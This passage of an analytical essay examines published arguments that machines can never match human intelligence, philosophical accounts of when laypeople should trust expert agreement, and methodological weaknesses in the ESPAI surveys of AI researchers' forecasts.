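He shows the problem with the proof by replacing human behaviour with the labelled photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection for training image recognition. The proof works just as well, which would mean that no computer can learn to classify those photographs, yet computers have been doing so since 2012. The proof would even apply to telling bright images from dark ones.

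A defender could try to repair the proof by pointing out that people can carry out complicated algorithms, some of which produce results nobody could learn to predict. Guerzhoy replies that people usually do this with pen and paper, and that learning to predict the results may be easier if the data include the intermediate steps. Some human behaviour is certainly unlearnable. If a person enciphers messages with a secret random key, no system could learn to predict them, but no human observer could either, and that failure wouldn't show a lack of intelligence.

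Guerzhoy also notes that real learning systems, such as the networks that first did well on ImageNet, have built-in tendencies that suit certain kinds of data. A valid proof would have to show that no such tendencies could make human behaviour learnable. His objection seems decisive against the proof as published.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith make the broadest claim. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* came out in 2022, with a second edition in 2025, and Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate the argument:

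1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially and for limited purposes.
3. A computer can only carry out mathematical models.
4. So no computer will reproduce human intelligence.

They describe themselves as strict materialists. They argue that nobody can obtain the model needed to simulate a brain, not that the brain's workings would be uncomputable if we knew them. Simulating a brain by the laws of quantum physics, they say, would require the starting state of roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles, together with everything around the brain that affects it. So they too reject the premise that a computer can calculate what the brain does closely enough, but they do so because people cannot find out what the computer would need to know.

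Much of their case depends on a property called ergodicity. In an ergodic process, what happens to one individual over a long time matches the average over all individuals. Their example of a process without this property is a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. A player who starts with $100 has, on average, $105 after one round. But a player who wins once and loses once has $90. Nearly everyone who keeps playing ends up with almost nothing, while a few lucky winners keep the average rising.

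Landgrebe and Smith think that human behaviour and its surroundings also lack ergodicity, so their past is an unreliable guide to their future. The standard theory of machine learning assumes that a system will be used on the same kinds of cases it was trained on. If the cases change, good results in training don't guarantee that the system will work well in use.

The lack of a guarantee doesn't prove that the system will fail. Nothing guarantees that a doctor will recognise a disease she wasn't trained on, though she may. Landgrebe and Smith say that human brains respond adequately to new situations without preparation, and they call this intelligence. But brains do this without a complete mathematical model of the world, so it evidently doesn't require one.

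A machine doesn't need a complete model of the brain to match what people can do. Landgrebe and Smith argue that intelligent behaviour requires the whole human system to work, because illness or intoxication in one part is enough to damage it. This shows that people need all their parts, but not that every intelligent system needs the same ones, just as a petrol car's need for spark plugs doesn't mean that an electric car needs them.

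Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that the behaviour in human dialogue cannot be modelled mathematically, so no program can emulate it and AGI is impossible. Yet GPT-4.5 usually passed for the human in the Turing test that Johnson cites. Short chats are much easier than the open-ended dialogue they had in mind, but the program got that far without any model of the human organism. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, compare what machines can do to a weather forecast, which emulates the weather only partially. Human forecasters also understand the weather only partially, and a machine only has to be as good as they are.

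They also reply to the argument that an exact simulation of a brain would be intelligent. They say the simulation would reproduce only one possible course of events and couldn't predict an open environment. But the aim is to match a person's abilities, not to predict events.

Landgrebe and Smith respond to rising test scores by arguing that many tests are unreliable. They cite OpenAI's audit of 138 problems from a popular programming test, which found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. They sensibly add that bad tests do not prove machines incapable, but they predict that machines will fail on tests that are constantly renewed with material the machines have never seen. The steep rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores counts against this prediction so far, but it could still be right, because developers may have prepared their systems for that type of puzzle.

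### Why Searle does not belong on the list

People often name John Searle alongside these critics because of his Chinese room, a thought experiment he published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he follows the rules to choose which symbols to send back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding, because a computer, like the man, only follows rules for handling symbols.

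Many philosophers reply that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand a word.

Whoever is right in that dispute, Searle's story assumes a program whose answers match a Chinese speaker's. It is an argument against what he called "strong AI", and it gives no reason to expect a machine's answers to be worse than a person's.

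Chalmers distinguishes what it takes to simulate a person's physical actions from what it takes to produce awareness. He tentatively places Searle among those who think computation is enough for the simulation but not for awareness. Penrose thinks it is enough for neither. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise classes the Gödel argument as an objection about inputs and outputs, and so about what a computer can do.

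According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, Searle partly defended Penrose against his critics in 1997. That doesn't mean he accepted Penrose's conclusion, and Searle's Chinese room argument doesn't support it. Landgrebe and Smith, by contrast, deny both that machines will understand anything and that they will match what people can do.

### Answered or only outvoted?

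One valid argument that machines will never match human intelligence would settle the question, however many researchers expected the opposite. It therefore matters whether critics have answered the dissenters' reasoning or merely outnumber them.

Critics have dealt with the Gödel arguments at length. In 1995 the journal *Psyche* published nine commentaries on Penrose's second book, including *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* by McCarthy (1995), who had helped propose the Dartmouth workshop. Penrose replied that only Chalmers had addressed his central new argument in detail, and that critics presumed there had to be a flaw somewhere. His complaint was fair in 1996, but several logicians have since examined that argument closely.

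The Stanford Encyclopedia entry reports a "wide consensus" that the Gödel arguments fail. Raatikainen, who wrote it, is a critic of the arguments, but the 2019 review describes expert opinion similarly, adding that the critics agree less about what exactly is wrong. That disagreement is some reason to discount the consensus, because people who reject a proof for many different reasons may have started by rejecting its conclusion. Still, Lucas's argument requires that people can recognise the consistency of any consistent system they are given, and none of his replies shows that they can.

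Gödel himself believed the human mind surpasses any machine. But he thought his theorem proved only that either this is true or there are mathematical problems no person could ever solve. He rejected the second possibility on philosophical grounds but did not claim to have disproved it.

Guerzhoy answered the intractability proof in the year it appeared by identifying a step that anyone with some training can check. Many AI researchers dismissed Dreyfus in the 1960s and 1970s, but the field later largely gave up trying to write common sense down as rules. He was right about the method while he was in the minority, which is a good reason to read dissenters' arguments before counting how many dissenters there are. Part of Landgrebe and Smith's case rests on predictions about how machines will do on new tests, so that part will be settled by test results sooner than by philosophical debate.

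Nobody knows whether the anonymous respondents who answered "never" had any of these arguments in mind. The failure of an impossibility proof also doesn't show that a machine that matches human intelligence will ever exist. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved computers can't learn human behaviour, and says he has not proved that they can.

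## The case for trusting expert agreement

Most people can't judge a dispute about Gödel's theorem or learning theory, but they can find out that most of the AI researchers polled expect machines to match human intelligence, and that only a few percent firmly disagree. Everyone already depends on experts for most of what they know, and the case for moving towards the majority's opinion starts from this. It is harder to say how far to move, because that depends on how the experts came to agree.

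### Why an outsider should defer at all

A smoker may believe that cigarettes cause lung cancer without having read any studies. The philosopher Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that her belief is rational as long as she has good reasons to think that somebody else has good reasons for it. This kind of reason is odd because the case against cigarettes gets no stronger when she hears about it, and somebody she relies on, directly or indirectly, must still have done the research. But if such reasons didn't count, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more.

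Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent roughly 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors wouldn't have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number.

He concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. Someone who insisted on judging everything personally would have cruder and less reliable beliefs than someone who deferred to experts. A layperson may raise objections, but only experts can tell whether an objection is any good. A reader who finds Lucas's argument convincing after an evening's thought should therefore consider that most logicians who have studied it do not. She may have to accept that the argument fails even though it still seems right to her.

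Hardwig accepts that a layperson can reasonably refuse to defer if the experts have a stake in the answer, are lying, or are giving in to pressure from colleagues. If the best experts are divided, he thinks she should suspend judgement where she can. He also ties expertise to long and systematic inquiry, and expects it to make people more accurate only where such inquiry can help settle the question. Such inquiry clearly helps with questions about lung cancer, but it is less clear that it helps predict what machines will do in the distant future.

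Linda Zagzebski, in her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012), holds that an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons rather than just be added to them. Some arithmetic shows the appeal of this view. Suppose an expert is right about 80% of yes-or-no questions and a layperson about 60%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Over 100 questions, they will disagree on about 44. The expert will be right on about 32 of those and the layperson on about 12. Unless the layperson can tell which 12, she does best to side with the expert every time.

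Critics such as the philosopher Jennifer Lackey object that someone who has set aside all her own reasons can't recognise when an authority has said something outrageous. The same arithmetic also counts against replacing a layperson's judgement entirely with an expert's. The expert is right on 48 of the 56 questions where they agree (86%), but on only 32 of the 44 where they disagree (73%). So the layperson should side with the expert in both cases, but less confidently when she disagrees.

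### How much agreement should change a belief

Agreement is evidence for a claim if experts would be more likely to agree on it if it were true than if it were false. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, and multiplying a person's odds by this ratio gives her new odds:

new odds = old odds × P(agreement if true) / P(agreement if false)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that machines will ever match human intelligence, then learns that most experts expect them to. If there was a 90% chance that most experts would come to expect this if it is true, and a 60% chance if it is false, their agreement is 1.5 times as likely if it is true. Her odds rise from 1:1 to 1.5:1, which is a probability of 60%. If the chance of experts agreeing on a false claim was only 20%, the ratio is 4.5 and her probability rises to about 82%.

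These numbers are invented, but they can also show how much depends on where a person starts:

| Belief before hearing of the agreement | After, with a ratio of 1.5 | After, with a ratio of 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 33% |
| 50% | 60% | 82% |
| 90% | 93% | 98% |

In both examples the experts had a 90% chance of agreeing if the claim was true, so the dispute is over how likely they would be to agree if it was false. People who find the agreement impressive think the thousands of people working on the problem would probably have noticed any fatal obstacle. Others think that people who choose to build intelligent machines would expect to succeed whether or not there was one.

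How much expert agreement counts also depends on what the experts agree about. They can't observe the future, so their agreement is evidence about it only if it reflects things that exist now, such as how brains work and how well engineers can imitate them. It is therefore better evidence that a machine with human-level intelligence is possible than that someone will build one.

### When a larger majority means more

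It seems natural that 1,000 experts should count for more than ten. The classic argument for this is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century French mathematician. The theorem assumes that each member of a group is more likely than not to be right about a yes-or-no question, and that the members judge independently. The majority is then more likely to be right than any one member, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

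If 101 judges are each right 60% of the time, an average of 60.6 of them will be right, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread) of about 4.9. The majority is wrong only when 50 or fewer are right, which is about two standard deviations below the average. That happens about 2% of the time, so the majority is right about 98% of the time, compared with 60% for a single judge.

If a group's members are usually wrong, the theorem implies that their majority is even more likely to be wrong. If each of the 101 were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right about 2% of the time. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more accurate than novices', or even than chance. If that holds for long-range questions about AI, polling more researchers won't help.

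The theorem also fits the AI polls badly. If researchers judged independently and each had a 60% chance of being right, roughly 40% would be in the minority. But in the two polls that best measured firm disbelief, only about 4% were. Either each researcher is much more reliable than the judges in the example, or something is pushing most of them in the same direction, and the size of the majority can't show which.

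#### Followers add nothing

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) describes a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand such followers are no better evidence than the guru alone. Similarly, hearing a rumour from four people is no better evidence than hearing it from one if they all got it from the same source and none of them checked it.

He proves the point with likelihood ratios. Suppose two experts, X and Y, both believe a claim. The ratio for the pair is the ratio for X multiplied by a second fraction:

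P(Y agrees with X if the claim is true) / P(Y agrees with X if the claim is false)

Suppose X has a 60% chance of believing the claim if it is true and a 40% chance if it is false, which is a ratio of 1.5. What Y adds depends on how she reached her opinion:

| How Y reached her opinion | Y's fraction | Ratio for both | Belief, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies X every time | 1 / 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
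| Follows X 80% of the time, whether or not X is right | 0.8 / 0.8 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Checks X's reasoning, and agrees 80% of the time if X is right and 60% if X is wrong | 0.8 / 0.6 | 2 | 67% |
| Judges independently, as reliably as X | 0.6 / 0.4 | 2.25 | 69% |

In the second row, Y's agreement is worthless because it has nothing to do with the truth. This is less obvious than in the first row because she sometimes disagrees with X, which makes her look like an independent thinker. In the third row, she starts from X's opinion but still adds something because she would catch some of his mistakes.

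The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman, roughly, that an outsider could assume experts are independent unless she has evidence that they are not. Goldman rejected this. Even if two people in a field never influence each other directly, the same teachers or leading figures have often influenced both.

Miller (2013), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, objects that Goldman's test undervalues cooperation. Researchers who argue with one another and divide up the work become less independent, but they often reach better conclusions. Miller is right. A panel of 20 that has spent a week testing its members' arguments may deserve more trust than any member did beforehand, but an outsider should still treat its report as one very good opinion rather than 20 separate ones.

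#### The effective number of opinions

Real experts are neither clones nor strangers. One way to measure what a partly dependent group is worth is to ask how many fully independent opinions would be equally informative. For *n* opinions with an average correlation of *r* between them, the usual formula is

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The average of *n* independent estimates has 1/*n* times the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of a single estimate. If the errors of any two estimates have correlation *r*, the variance of the average is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* times that of a single estimate. The effective number of independent estimates is the size of the independent group whose average would have the same variance.

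The latest ESPAI round had 1,580 respondents. The formula gives very different values for them depending on the correlation:

| Average correlation | Effective number of opinions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,580 |
| 0.01 | 94 |
| 0.05 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 5 |

A correlation of 0.2 isn't especially high, but it makes 1,580 people only about as informative as five independent ones. Adding more people barely helps, because the effective number of independent people can never exceed 1/*r*, which is five here. Five independent judges who are each right 60% of the time reach a correct majority about 68% of the time, compared with 98% for 101 such judges.

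The 0.2 is an illustrative figure, not a measured correlation between AI researchers' opinions. The formula is also only approximate for majority votes, because it was made for averages and the pattern of dependence matters as well as its strength. Suppose that about 45% of a very large group copies one guru, everyone else judges alone, and each person, including the guru, is right 60% of the time. The average correlation is about 0.2. Whenever the guru is wrong, his followers and the independent judges who are also wrong form a majority, so the majority is right only 60% of the time, as often as he is.

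### Why a few dissenters can help

Dellsén argues in *Consensus versus Unanimity* that a large majority with some dissent is often better evidence for a theory than complete agreement. Once most experts have accepted a theory, nearly all the rest might adopt it without looking at the evidence, which he calls groupthink. Groupthink would tend to produce unanimity, so unanimity is a reason to suspect it.

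His example of conformity is René Blondlot, an eminent French physicist who announced in the early 20th century that he had discovered a new kind of radiation, N-rays. Several other French physicists then reported seeing them, but N-rays did not exist.

Dellsén imagines a case with 100 experts. A layperson knows that at least 51 accept a theory, and she thinks there is a 1% chance of groupthink. If there is no groupthink, each of the other 49 has a 90% chance of accepting the theory if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false. On these assumptions, the theory gets the most support when 95 of the 100 experts accept it, and agreement among all 100 is only about as convincing as agreement among 86.

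This is because 49 experts who judged separately would almost never all agree. Even if the theory were true, the chance would be 0.9<sup>49</sup>, or about 0.6%. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that groupthink would lead all 100 experts to accept the theory one time in five and exactly 95 to accept it one time in 20, and that the layperson starts with even odds on the theory. Her probability of groupthink rises from 1% to about 41% if she learns that all 100 accept it, but falls to about 0.5% if she learns that exactly 95 do.

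Dellsén argues that dissent can make the majority view more believable, depending on what the layperson finds likely beforehand. His argument excludes matters on which experts could hardly be wrong, such as whether the Earth is round, but it applies to human-level AI, where they could easily be wrong. By this reasoning, the few percent who answered "never" make the majority view slightly more believable than it would be if no one had dissented.

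But dissent is good evidence only against nearly complete copying. In the example where 45% copy a guru, many people dissent, yet the majority is no more reliable than he is.

Dellsén argues in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus* that disagreement about related matters can also strengthen the case for trusting a consensus. Experts who agree on a poorly supported theory probably have low standards for agreeing, so they would tend to agree on other theories in their field. If they argue about most things but agree on one, they are more likely to have good grounds for it. AI researchers do disagree about related matters, including when computers will match human intelligence, large language models, and whether they need a fundamental breakthrough.

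This argument is strongest when experts have examined what they agree on as critically as what they dispute. An engineer may demand strong evidence before believing that a new training method works, yet never have questioned the idea that the brain is a kind of computer, which she picked up as a student. Her arguments about training methods wouldn't be evidence that she had examined that idea.

A specialist who trusts her colleagues' judgement may well form more accurate beliefs than one who works everything out alone, as Hardwig's argument suggests. But her opinion then gives everyone else less additional evidence. In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén defends judging for oneself as an appropriate ideal for experts, even if it isn't one for everybody.

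### What an outsider can check

Hardwig had described trust in experts as at least partly blind. Goldman replies that a layperson who can't judge the experts' reasons may still have reasons of her own for trusting one side more than another. He lists five kinds of evidence she could use:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'
- how many other experts agree with each side
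- assessments of the experts by people qualified to judge them, including formal qualifications
- the experts' interests and biases
- their past record of being right.

#### Arguments

A layperson can't follow many of the steps in an expert argument, but she can see whether each side answers the other's objections. If one side replies to every objection and the other leaves objections unanswered, Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the first side has greater expertise, even if she can't assess the replies. Speed and polish are much weaker evidence, because a well-coached witness can have both without knowing much.

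To apply this test to AI, we need to know whether the majority has answered the people who say "never", and whether those people have replied. This is easy to check in the debate over Gödel's theorem, because both sides published their replies, but most people who fill in a survey never have to defend their answers.

#### Qualifications

A doctorate shows that established experts in a field were satisfied that someone knew its methods and basic facts. It is useful evidence only if those methods and facts bear on the question. An outsider therefore needs to know how much a person trained to build current AI systems, or to study one part of the brain, can tell from that training about what later machines could do.

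#### Interests

Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The difference doesn't prove that anybody lied, and companies may have chosen to sponsor studies of more promising drugs, but it is a strong reason to consider who funded a study when judging its conclusions.

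A bias shared by a whole field is harder to detect, because the other experts an outsider might ask have it too. Goldman mentions researchers who habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence because their field competes for money. AI researchers have obvious reasons to want people to believe that their work will succeed. Neuroscientists have less to gain from that belief, though some work for AI companies or receive AI funding. If researchers with no financial stake gave noticeably different answers from those with a large one, that would suggest such a bias.

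#### Track records

Goldman thinks an expert's past success may be the best evidence for trusting them, because a layperson can often check a prediction after the event even if she could never have made it. He gives the example of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, in 2130. Few people can work out today whether it will happen, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. An astronomer who has been right about many eclipses has earned trust about the next one. To use this test on AI researchers, an outsider would need a list of their earlier predictions about AI that have since come true or failed.

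Some philosophers doubt that such tests help much when experts conflict. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 critique of Goldman's approach, argues that a novice in such cases can't reliably get from doubt to a better justified judgement. Goldman admits that laypeople often lack the information they would need, and he is wary of going by numbers when the two sides are close in size. He is more willing to do so when nearly all the other experts are on one side and the layperson has reason to think them at least partly independent. Enough experts agree about human-level AI to meet the first condition, so the one left to check is their independence.

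### What best explains the agreement

Miller suggests asking why the experts agree, because their agreement is good evidence if the best explanation for it is that they know something. He lists three other explanations. They may have been lucky, like someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock. Something may be misleading all of them, such as a shared prejudice or evidence that happens to point the wrong way. Or they may have agreed for reasons unrelated to the truth. For example, in 1956, geneticists on a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences hid serious disagreements about safe levels of radiation, partly because they feared physicists would claim the subject and thought the public couldn't cope with uncertainty.

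The philosopher Aviezer Tucker proposed that knowledge is the best explanation for a consensus that is large and unforced, and whose members share no bias or interest that would explain it. Miller thinks this is too generous, because different biases can happen to favor the same conclusion. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, most doctors believed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, when the usual cause was a bacterium. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the bacterial theory in 1954. Physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive. Drug companies earned more from patients who took antacids for years than they would have from a single course of antibiotics. These people had no single bias in common, but their different biases together kept the false theory in place until 1984, when Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacterium and cured himself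 with antibiotics.

Miller therefore sets three conditions. The more fully a consensus meets them, the more likely the experts are to know that what they agree on is true.

#### Shared standards

The experts must use the same standards of evidence and the same basic concepts, or they may only seem to agree. They can still differ on some interpretations. Physicists, for example, disagree about what quantum mechanics means but use the same mathematics and expect the same experimental results.

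Before applying this condition to AI, an outsider needs to know whether respondents pictured the same kind of machine and would accept the same evidence that it had arrived. ESPAI's definitions help, but the unexplained gap between the dates respondents gave for HLMI and for full automation of labour is a reason for caution.

Miller also counts a claim as a consensus only if the members of a community have accepted it together, as a position they will reason from and defend as a group. A poll of privately formed opinions can't establish that by itself. An outsider would also need to know whether researchers in either field rely on the claim in their work, as medical researchers rely on the claim that HIV causes AIDS.

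#### Different kinds of evidence

For expert agreement on a claim to deserve trust, several lines of evidence must appear to support the claim, and the experts must not be ignoring or suppressing evidence against it. A pattern that shows up under different types of microscope is probably in the sample and not a fault of one instrument. Similarly, a claim supported by several methods is less likely to result from an error in one of them.

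The majority's case fits this condition quite well. The argument from the brain and the argument from progress use different evidence, and either could fail even if the other held. But the polls don't show how many respondents had either argument in mind.

#### Different kinds of people

Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, supported by several types of study. Tobacco companies then turn out to have paid for all the studies, directly or indirectly. The evidence looks as varied as before, but the best explanation of the agreement is now the companies' money. Miller therefore requires the experts themselves to be diverse, with different employers, sources of funding and backgrounds. This diversity also gives some protection against biases nobody has thought of.

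It helps to check whether the expectation is as common at universities as at AI companies, in countries with different attitudes to technology, and among people who know the subject well but chose not to make a career of it. Philosopher Miriam Solomon, in *Scientific consensus needs dissent*, similarly argues that laypeople can and should examine how experts reached a consensus.

AI researchers and neuroscientists together could satisfy Miller's conditions better than either group does alone, because they study different things and have different interests. Suppose that agreement among AI researchers has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and that agreement among neuroscientists independently has the same ratio. Together they would raise a 50% probability to 69%, whereas either alone would raise it to 60%. A neuroscientist who expects machines to match people because of what she knows about neurons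 adds evidence to that of an AI researcher who expects it because of recent progress, but she adds none if she expects it only because AI researchers do.

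## Whether the surveys show a real consensus

Most of the published criticism of AI surveys is about ESPAI. Critics say it polls people who already believe in the goal, that its questions steer their answers, and that the headline dates depend on how the team processes the responses. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, has replied to many of these charges. Some of the faults are real but affect only the estimates of when machines will match people. Others also weaken the evidence that machines ever will.

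### Who becomes an AI researcher

Someone who thinks intelligent machines are impossible has little reason to spend her career trying to build them. Suppose that half of all computer science students expect machines to match people one day, and that these students are nine times as likely as the others to go into AI. Then 90% of AI researchers will expect it. That majority would reflect who joined the field and would be no evidence about what machines can do.

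ESPAI can't test for this, because it surveys only people already in the field. But the charge assumes that people join AI for its most ambitious goal. Many probably join for the pay, or to work on something narrower, such as finding tumours in scans. People who had built their careers around human-level machines would presumably have thought hard about when to expect them, yet only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought hard about that question.

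Researchers might also come to believe in the goal after they join, because their jobs and grants depend on other people believing in it. If so, those at companies should be more confident than those at universities. Grace and colleagues used public information about respondents to check whether forecasts varied with characteristics such as where they worked. Most characteristics made no significant difference, and the exceptions they report are gender and the region where people studied. This is only a partial test, since academics also need grants and may hope for a company job later.

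Recent forecasts also offer some evidence against the worry that experts exaggerate progress because they have money at stake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that AI experts had underestimated progress, and that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. Mostly, only the leaders of AI companies had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd isn't a neutral judge, since he had argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030. Being right about the next 18 months also doesn't guarantee that a researcher is right about what is eventually possible. Still, if researchers habitually exaggerated, they would probably have overestimated progress over those 18 months.

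A better survey would ask people who understand AI but chose another career. The closest group so far is LEAP's superforecasters, whose median chance of AGI before 2100 was 80%, the same as the experts'. But some of them may have just adopted the experts' view.

### Who replies

The response rate was 15% in 2023 and about 10% in 2024, so believers could dominate the results if they were much more likely than sceptics to reply. If 90% of the 2023 respondents expected HLMI to exist one day, but only half of the 18,459 people with working addresses did, believers would have been nine times as likely to reply. About 2,500 of 9,230 believers would have replied (27%), compared with about 280 of 9,230 sceptics (3%).

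Grace and colleagues found nothing close to that when they looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. The largest difference was in people working in industry, who were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents. Women were 66% as common. But these are differences in personal characteristics, and differences in opinion between the two groups could matter more.

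Opinions can affect who replies only if people know what the survey is about. The invitation was vague, but it named some of the organisers and linked to earlier rounds. Grace varied the affiliations and logos on the 2022 invitations and saw no systematic effect on response rates, though she says this wasn't a careful experiment.

In 2023, 3,270 people opened the survey and 492 (15%) left without answering anything. Even if all 492 left because they thought HLMI would never exist, and 4% of those who stayed agreed with them, sceptics would make up only about 18% of the people who opened it. The results could still be unrepresentative if the roughly 15,000 people who never opened the survey hold different views.

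#### The published objections

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He objected, among other things, that some questions told respondents to assume HLMI will eventually exist, which not every AI researcher takes for granted. Those questions asked how good or bad HLMI would be for humanity, so they don't directly affect the forecasts of when it will arrive. But they could discourage people who doubt it ever will from taking part.

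In 2024 Grace's team gave people who declined the survey a link where they could explain why. Only 12 used it, and two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. Twelve responses are too few to tell how often people decline because of their opinions.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, had two other complaints. She said that the six venues leave out the main conferences on AI and ethics, and that junior people are likelier to reply because they get less email. She seems to be right about who replies, since authors with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as people in general. But neither citations nor years in the field made a significant difference to the HLMI dates. (Those comparisons used groups of 36 to 65 people, so they could easily have missed a moderate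 difference.)

The HLMI date from the four technical venues added in the 2023 survey was within about three months of the date from the two original conferences. People who publish on AI ethics might differ more, but nobody knows in which direction.

The survey probably also misses many people at the leading AI companies. According to Portfolio, the survey's organisers think this is because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. Including more of the companies' researchers would probably make the predicted dates earlier and "never" a less common answer, but it would also add the people with the most money at stake.

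Critics also point out that AI Impacts has received money from organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly treated AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Grace replies that funding for this work has been easy to find, so her team has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to respondents. The dispute is mainly about the survey's estimates of the risk of human extinction.

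If the survey attracted too many people who fear AI, it could overstate the share of experts who think HLMI will ever arrive, since people who fear AI presumably expect it to become very capable. In 2023, 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. If 90% of all respondents expected HLMI, including everyone in that group, then 89% of the other respondents would expect it too.

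Grace accepts that non-response bias is "hard to eliminate". She suggests paying some people much more than $50 and seeing whether their answers differ, which would be a better test than comparing job titles.

### Two questions with nearly the same meaning

In 2023 the combined forecast put a 50% chance on HLMI by 2047 and on FAOL by 2116, a gap of 69 years. In the 2024 round the dates were 2042 and 2098, a gap of 56 years. The two milestones are so similar that their dates should nearly coincide.

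No respondent contradicted herself, because different people answered the two questions. But the team assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have had similar opinions. If each group had answered the other's question, its date would probably have differed by decades.

Grace and colleagues mention two differences between the questions that might help explain the gap. Only the HLMI respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the FAOL respondents could allow for a war or a collapse. Before answering the FAOL question, respondents also had to forecast the automation of four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. The jobs they named were most often in computing and mathematics, followed by science and healthcare. Someone who has just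 thought about the hardest job to automate is likely to give a later date than someone who reads "every task" and pictures ordinary work.

Some respondents may also have misread the question. The survey told people to think about feasibility and not adoption, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a published report on forecasting, describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment. A busy researcher answering the survey could have made the same mistake.

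The two forecasts haven't even moved together. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved a year earlier, while the FAOL date moved more than 25 years later. Between 2022 and 2023, the FAOL date moved 48 years earlier. Someone who followed only one of the questions would have a very different idea of how expert opinion had changed from someone who followed only the other.

Articles that quote the survey's forecasts usually give only the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is earlier than the date for full automation of labour (FAOL). Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 answers for AI Impacts, checked 20 articles that cite the survey. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

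He also found that respondents were deeply split on FAOL. When he plotted the probabilities that their fitted curves give for 2080 and 2100, he found one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. The forecast of about 50% for the early 22nd century therefore comes partly from averaging the answers of people who are almost sure that full automation will happen by then with those of people who are almost sure it won't. The HLMI answers didn't split in this way.

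The fitted curves may exaggerate the split. Half of the FAOL respondents gave probabilities only for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so their curves' values for 2100 are extrapolations.

### The same question in two formats

Respondents' forecasts also depend on whether ESPAI's team gives them probabilities and asks for years, or gives them dates and asks for probabilities. These were the median answers on HLMI in 2023:

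| Format | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given probabilities | 10% within 5 years | 50% within 20 years | 90% within 50 years |
| Given dates | 10% within 10 years | 30% within 20 years | 50% within 40 years |

The typical respondent in the first group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, while the typical respondent in the second gave it a 30% chance. Grace and colleagues' combined forecasts reached 50% after 17 years for the first group and 34 years for the second. The format had a similar effect in 2016 and 2022.

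One possible reason is that each format contains a hint. A person asked for the year by which she is 90% sure it will happen may assume that a sensible answer exists and look for a year that isn't absurdly far away. Someone asked for the probability within 10 years can easily enter a small number, then raise it a little for each later date.

Many respondents probably make up their minds as they read the question, since few of them have thought much about it before. If they had settled opinions, the format would hardly matter, just as an astronomer who knew when the next eclipse was due would give compatible answers either way. Adamczewski mentions a stricter view, that expert opinion about the date is "undefined or unstable", but he thinks combining the answers is still useful.

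The dates are still informative, because respondents' forecasts moved earlier between 2022 and 2023 by more than the difference in format could explain. Even the later of the two 2023 forecasts, 34 years, was sooner than the 37 years that the 2022 survey gave for both formats combined.

The question format affects what the survey can show about whether respondents think HLMI will ever arrive, because only the first group can answer "never". In the second group, someone certain that HLMI is impossible enters 0% three times, and so does someone certain that it will arrive in 2300.

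### Curves that always reach 100%

The ESPAI team uses its gamma curves to combine answers from both formats. These curves always rise to 100% eventually, so the combined forecast can't show what probability respondents give to HLMI never existing.

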